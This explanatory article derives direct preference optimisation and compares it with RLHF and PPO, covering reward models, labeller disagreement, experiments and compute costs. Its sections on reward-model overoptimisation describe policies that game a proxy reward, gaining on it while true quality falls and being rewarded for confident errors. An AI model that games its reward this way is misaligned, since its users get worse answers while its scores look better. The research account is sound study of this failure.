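# Direct preference optimisation: training a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning

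## How models are trained on human preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a mark on the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that OpenAI and other developers were using to turn raw language models into assistants. DPO starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how people choose between answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still dominant for alignment, the work of making a model's output match what people want.

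### Policies and preference pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 for early RLHF experiments on text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its answers are sequences of these tokens, so it spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible answers, most of them gibberish with a probability near zero. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions. Researchers call the language model in training a policy because it picks tokens as its actions.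 Training the policy moves probability from some answers to others.

A language model pre-trained on web text can continue documents plausibly, but it doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. SFT gives the model examples of good answers, but no information about which of two plausible answers is better, or by how much.

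A preference pair records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Suppose the prompt is "My father is 84 and insists on driving. Should I take away his keys?" One response advises taking the keys at once, because a crash could kill someone. The other suggests booking a driving assessment and leaving the decision with the father unless he fails it. A labeller, the person who compares the two, picks the assessment. The pair enters the dataset as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the chosen response (the winner) and the rejected response (the loser).

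Researchers came to favour comparisons over marks out of ten because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler and colleagues reported this problem, and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Ranking several answers at once also produces many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

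### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the policy writes, and people cannot score answers fast enough to keep up with training, so the reward model scores them instead. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$ instead of next-token probabilities.

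Fitting scores to comparisons requires some assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, a fact on which the derivation of DPO depends. The reward model's loss is then the negative log-probability of the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

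$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the right order.

The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it gives each answer one score for everybody. Disagreement over values and indecision about quality can therefore produce the same scores. Suppose 70% of labellers choose the driving assessment. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, whether seven people in ten firmly put the father's independence first and three firmly put road safety first, or all ten are mildly undecided.

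### Reinforcement learning under a penalty

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high scorers. Left unchecked, this would pull the policy towards whatever strange text happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges it for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalised objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

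The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Each answer's effective reward is its score minus $\beta$ times that log-ratio. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in most of the PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about 0.12 points. Ziegler and colleagues included the term to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, they also needed it to keep the text coherent, because they asked labellers to judge only style.

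Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the answers come from discrete random draws. The standard tool is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of PPO on a language model, the current policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the finished answers. A single score for several hundred tokens gives little indication of which tokens affected it, so another network, the value model, predicts from each point in the answer how well the answer will turn out. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token estimates how much better the answer turned out after that token than the value model predicted. PPO then takes several gradient steps on the batch to raise the probability of tokens with a positive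 advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one, and samples again.

Several steps on one batch can carry the policy too far, and PPO's remedy is to clip. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, once a good token has become 1.2 times as probable, raising its probability further brings no gain in that round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor penalty, though a single task made the second average negative. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but only the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model over the whole run.

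The stage therefore needs four models at once:

| Model | What it does | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No |
| Value model | Predicts the outcome from each token | Yes |

Reinforcement learning needs new answers from the policy in every round, and generating text is slow. It also needs four models in memory. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes one way to fit them, which is to load the SFT model once and represent the other three as small sets of add-on weights. Computation was less of an obstacle, at least for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pre-training. The training improved answers enough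 that their labellers preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### How the last stage goes wrong

Language models can collapse during PPO training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports policies that suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. The warning signs were shorter answers and a sharp drop in reward. In one configuration, training collapsed easily after 10 to 20 iterations. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* attributes such instability to large swings in the average and range of reward scores during training.

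In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe a collapse that is harder to spot because the reward kept climbing and the training loss converged. Answers grew longer and more formulaic, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found them better. The researchers recommend tracking answer length, the KL divergence and perplexity (which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own text) instead of relying on the reward curve.

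Results also depend on settings that have little to do with the idea of the method. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, listed more than 20 implementation details while reproducing OpenAI's summarisation work. They succeeded, though, with four seeds per model size and a single learning rate, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes its own PPO runs as quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges. PPO seems to work on language models, but it takes experience to run.

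Errors in the reward model are a deeper problem because better engineering of the training loop does not remove them. In one of Zheng and colleagues' test cases, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. The human label favoured a reply that asked for more detail. The reward model gave a higher score to a confident reply that wrongly described kleicha as a porridge, and training against such a model rewards the policy for confident errors.

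Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this goes. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and used those comparisons to fit smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies against the proxies and checked the answers with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the policy continued to gain on the proxy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

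$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak lies at $\log d=a/b-1$, and past it more training makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, while below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than one might hope: it acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to settings. Their gold model was also a single judge that never contradicted itself, which no group of labellers is.

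### What DPO removed

DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to get open versions of the RLHF pipeline to work, and that most "aligned" models had only been through SFT. DPO merged the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages into one classification loss on the preference pairs. It removed the separate reward model, the value model, PPO and the sampling of new answers during training. It kept the policy, the frozen reference model, the constant $\beta$, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the pairs themselves. Overoptimisation also remained a problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same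 rise and fall as an established finding. Because DPO has no reward model between the labels and the policy, any errors or one-sidedness in the labels affect the policy directly.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences they used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and were not a panel of subject experts. OpenAI screened them, partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, who also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

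The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on the preferences of four-fifths of them predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the model would also work for new contractors of the same kind, but it is not evidence about people the company would never have hired.

Some disagreement is about quality, and more care or knowledge would settle it. For instance, labellers in a hurry take shortcuts, and the model learns from the resulting choices. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. If one answer about the father's keys had misdescribed a driving assessment, a labeller who knew the subject would have caught the error.

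Other disagreement remains even when labellers are careful. Two labellers who are fully informed about elderly drivers can still weigh a man's independence against the safety of strangers differently, and so choose opposite responses without either making a mistake. To limit costs, most InstructGPT comparisons were given to only one labeller, so the data don't show which pairs labellers would have disagreed on. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that where a text affects a minority group, its members' preferences should perhaps count for more. A developer can only give them more weight if the dataset records which labeller made each choice.

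## How the DPO loss works

The penalised objective of RLHF has a simple exact solution, but it cannot be computed for a real language model because it contains a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the sum drops out if one works backwards from the best policy to the reward it maximises. This let them turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself.

### From the objective to the loss

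Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. The best policy under the KL penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

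$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms shows that $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta$ equals $\log\pi^*+\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the quantity to minimise leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big]-\log Z(x)=\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]-\log Z(x)$$

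The choice of policy does not affect $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

For any two answers, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Suppose again that 70% of labellers prefer the driving assessment to taking the father's keys, a reward gap of about 0.85 points. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the assessment grow by a factor of 7/3. With $\beta=0.1$, they grow by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. At small $\beta$, the optimal policy therefore gives the majority's answer almost every time, rather than 70% of the time, unless that answer's odds under the reference model are very low. DPO inherits this property from RLHF.

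Earlier researchers had already derived the formula for $\pi^*$, but $Z(x)$ made it hard to use. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of exactly 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

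$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss is the negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

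The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can be computed from the probabilities the two models assign to $y$ given $x$.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward in this form loses no generality, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Rewards that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and each such family contains exactly one reward of the DPO form. The sum also cancels under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, so DPO can train on a labeller's ranking of nine answers without first splitting it into 36 pairs.

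### The gradient and a worked pair

Write $m$ for the margin of a pair. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales the size of the change. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly by two points, and 0.12 for one it ranks correctly by two points.

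The weight helps keep training stable. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so without the weight, training would keep pushing those of rejected responses down at full strength indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

Consider one pair with $\beta=0.1$. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −50. (Values of this size are normal, because the log-probability of an answer adds up over all its tokens.) Training then changes them as follows:

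| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 | −58 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −50 | −55 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The chosen response has become about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. But because $\beta$ scales these changes down, the implied chance that a labeller picks the chosen response has risen only from 50% to 67%. With $\beta=0.5$, the same changes would give a margin of 3.5, a loss of 0.03 and a weight of 0.03, so this pair would have almost no further effect on training. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

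The margin measures how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed from the reference model. In this example, the loss has fallen and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the trained policy still gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one (log-probabilities of −55 and −58). The loss also doesn't depend on which response's log-probability changed. It would still be 0.403 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected response's by 8.

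### What the loss drops and what it keeps

The DPO loss takes fewer than ten lines of code. Its inputs are the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. Since the pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then keep only the policy in memory.

DPO needs no value model because $Z(x)$ cancels out of its loss. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline, measuring how well the reference model can be expected to do on a prompt. Leaving the baseline out of reinforcement learning does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates noisy, and a learned value model is one way to supply it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that several newer reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, also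 work without a value model. These methods still have to sample and score new answers during training.

DPO keeps the KL penalty in a weaker form. In PPO, the penalty applies to every response the policy samples, whereas DPO's loss contains log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, conclude that the constraint holds at the optimum of the loss but does not restrain the policy during training before it gets there, which they give as one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. They also warn that the implicit reward is unreliable for responses that the reference model considers very improbable, because the reward depends on a ratio to the reference model's probability.

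Raheja and Pochhi identify two sources of error in RLHF. It replaces comparisons between answers with a separate score for each, and it relies on the reward model to score answers unlike those the model was fitted to. They say DPO removes the reliance on a reward model but keeps the scores. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the policy itself now has to generalise from the pairs to new answers. DPO also keeps a single score per answer for everyone, so changing how it treats split votes requires a different label or a different loss.

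DPO also depends on where the responses came from. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model writes both responses and people then label them. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from a model they don't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

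### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Both methods aim at $\pi^*$, but they reach it only under demanding conditions, none of which real training fully meets. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both reach $\pi^*$ if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons are unlimited, training minimises every loss exactly, the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent $\pi^*$.

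**Finite data.** Most preference datasets hold one label per pair. If a pair's label never changes, its loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows. But if many people label the worked pair, and 67% pick the chosen response and 33% the other, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.7. Any larger margin raises the loss on the dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the rest.

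This difference bears on the claim by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods share an objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every chosen response a higher probability than its rejected partner. The worked pair violates this condition if the true reward gap is 0.7. Under the reference model, the chosen response's log-probability is 10 below the rejected one's. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 0.7 reduces that deficit by 7, so the chosen response is still 3 below at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues then show that widening the margin further would lower the DPO loss, and infer that DPO must reach a different policy.

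That step counts only the labels that the chosen response won. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.7 implies that a third of the labels go the other way. When those labels are included, DPO's optimum is the RLHF optimum, and an equation in Yang and colleagues' own appendix gives DPO this same solution. If labels never flipped, the step would work just as well for pairs that meet the condition, so the condition does not distinguish the methods. The paper is still right in its narrower warning that a policy can reach a low DPO loss while giving the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. To address this, Yang and colleagues subtract an extra amount from each pair's margin. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user queries, from 28.9% with DPO to 32.6%. The result shows that the change can help, but it does not settle the theoretical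 question.

Shi and colleagues give a different reason why limited data may hurt DPO more than RLHF. A reward model has to score only finished answers, but the probability that a policy gives to an early token must already reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. The policy therefore has to learn a more complicated function from the same labels. To measure the effect, they constructed a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a well-chosen reward estimator has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

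The proof is narrower than it looks from these numbers. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, and the fast rate is for an estimator that is hard to compute. The guarantee for a practical estimator is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's rate at those sample sizes. In the paper's small experiment, which is easier to interpret, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) was trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. An explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs shrank.

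Adding more labels to the same responses gives the model no information about answers missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains that the loss does not directly raise the probability of an excellent answer that is absent from the pairs. That probability will still change, because all answers share the same network weights and the probabilities must sum to one, but no label guides the change. PPO may sample such an answer during training and then raise its probability, provided that the reward model scores it highly. Raheja and Pochhi report an earlier theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the answers of every policy they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the best policy.

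Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy and has them labelled, can need far fewer comparisons than methods that learn only from the starting model's responses. They use a coverage number $C$, which is large when the model that wrote the responses rarely produces the kind of answer the best policy would give. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, any method limited to the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is ten million against about 4,600, ignoring constants. Training on the first batch makes the policy's own responses more informative, so it learns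 more from each later batch.

These rates assume a simplified family of policies and a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the size of the advantage will not carry over directly to language models. Kim and colleagues also designed a sampling scheme that developers can compute before training, and it converges in two rounds regardless of $C$. Much of the weakness of offline DPO may therefore come from which responses the pairs contain.

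The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. In a neural network, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows with a tiny example that this mismatch can make DPO harmful even with unlimited, clean labels.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first answer lowers that of the second, which is the best. At the start, $\theta=0$ and the three answers are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit reward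 gap between the two matches the true gap of one point. With $\beta=2$, this happens at about $\theta=0.5$. The probability of the best answer has then dropped from 33% to 19%, and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered $\theta$ instead, because the reward model would have scored the second answer highest.

A different mix of comparisons would have given a different policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO generally finds the closest match to the true reward that the policy can express, and that the number of comparisons for each pair of answers determines how closeness is measured. If the policy could express the true reward exactly, the mix would not matter. A model with billions of weights is far more flexible than the policy in this example, so it is uncertain how often the problem arises in practice. Gopalan and colleagues report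 that AuxDPO, a version of DPO with extra adjustable terms, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did when tested on language models.

RLHF has a second model that may be too limited, the reward model. Shi and colleagues worked out which method comes out ahead in each case, assuming unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
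| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

An experiment with GPT-2-large tested the pattern, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers, but DPO did better when the reward model was weakened by training only its last block and output layer. The runs used an online form of DPO, which samples during training, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

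### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. By default, they used $\beta=0.1$, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They did little tuning.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening, and a sentiment classifier, acting as the labeller, picked the more positive text in each pair. Because the classifier was also the true reward, the researchers could measure both terms of the penalised objective, the reward a policy gained and its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO obtained the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat PPO both with a learned reward model and with direct access to the classifier's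 scores.

Shi and colleagues attribute the result to a weak reward model, which Rafailov and colleagues had built from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. This could explain why PPO fell behind when it used the learned reward, but not why it fell behind when it used the true scores. In those runs PPO must have optimised the same objective less well, because of either the algorithm or its settings.

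The summarisation task used Reddit posts and an existing set of human preferences between summaries. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, but DPO's did not. On news articles, which the training data did not include, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

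Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly. Human raters chose DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% with a simpler prompt, so changing the prompt was enough to change the winner. The human raters agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons, which also suggests that the difference in quality was modest.

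The dialogue task used Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses to obtain a reference model, then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It did about as well as generating 128 answers to each prompt and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for everyday use.

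The dialogue comparison had no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. Later comparisons, including *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used better reward models and were less favourable to DPO.

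## Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

For a developer who has preference pairs, DPO takes far less compute than PPO and has fewer parts that can fail. But in most controlled comparisons since 2023, PPO has given somewhat better results, most clearly on code. Much of its advantage seems to come from sampling new answers during training. DPO can do this too, but that makes it more complicated.

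### Memory, compute and engineering

Memory is often the first obstacle to PPO. At two bytes per weight, the four models in a PPO run take up 56 gigabytes if each has seven billion parameters, and training adds gradients and optimiser state for the two models being trained. *RS-DPO* (2024) describes PPO runs on eight A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes each. The researchers had to store the policy and reward model at one byte per weight to fit them into that memory. Sampling also needs more memory as the answers grow longer.

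DPO leaves more room to reduce memory use. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, describes two techniques that made it easier to run DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. The developers computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, and they passed the chosen and rejected responses through the policy one after the other instead of together. The training losses were almost identical to those of the standard implementation.

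PPO takes much more computing time than DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO training of a 13-billion-parameter model took three days on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, and fitting the reward model took about ten hours. DPO took nine hours on the same data, about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The researchers used clusters of two sizes and did not count arithmetic operations, so these figures compare elapsed time, not total computation. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar ratio, with 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for offline training on 100,000 samples each, although its offline methods were its own rather than DPO and its PPO system was not fully optimised.

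DPO takes about as much compute as SFT. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports 8 GPU-hours for DPO and 9 for SFT on GPT-2, 48 and 52 on Pythia-2.8B, and 49 and 30 on a Llama 2 model. A team with enough compute to fine-tune its model usually has enough to run DPO as well.

PPO takes longer than DPO mainly because of sampling, which took up more than 95% of PPO's training time in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Faster text generation would therefore narrow the gap in training time considerably. The researchers tried to speed up sampling by having the model answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the policy had changed by the time it trained on the later answers in each batch, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO's 61.0 on the same pairs.

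PPO also needs more expertise, because poor settings can leave a model worse than before preference training. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Before PPO, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic PPO run reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised it to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. The same three changes made little difference on a dialogue task.

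The reward model or the prompts can also make a PPO run go badly. *RS-DPO* reports that a weaker reward model made the policy significantly worse. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached an average score of 65.8 with PPO and a large reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average to 58.9, below the 61.3 the model had scored after SFT alone.

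DPO has fewer settings and a simpler training loop than reinforcement learning, but it depends heavily on its data, which can take extra work to prepare. Xu and colleagues applied it to SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and constructed the pairs so that safety took priority. The first DPO model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time, while PPO from the same starting model reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The last step made the answers much less helpful, because the discarded pairs had shown the model which of two safe answers was more useful.

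### The controlled comparisons of 2024

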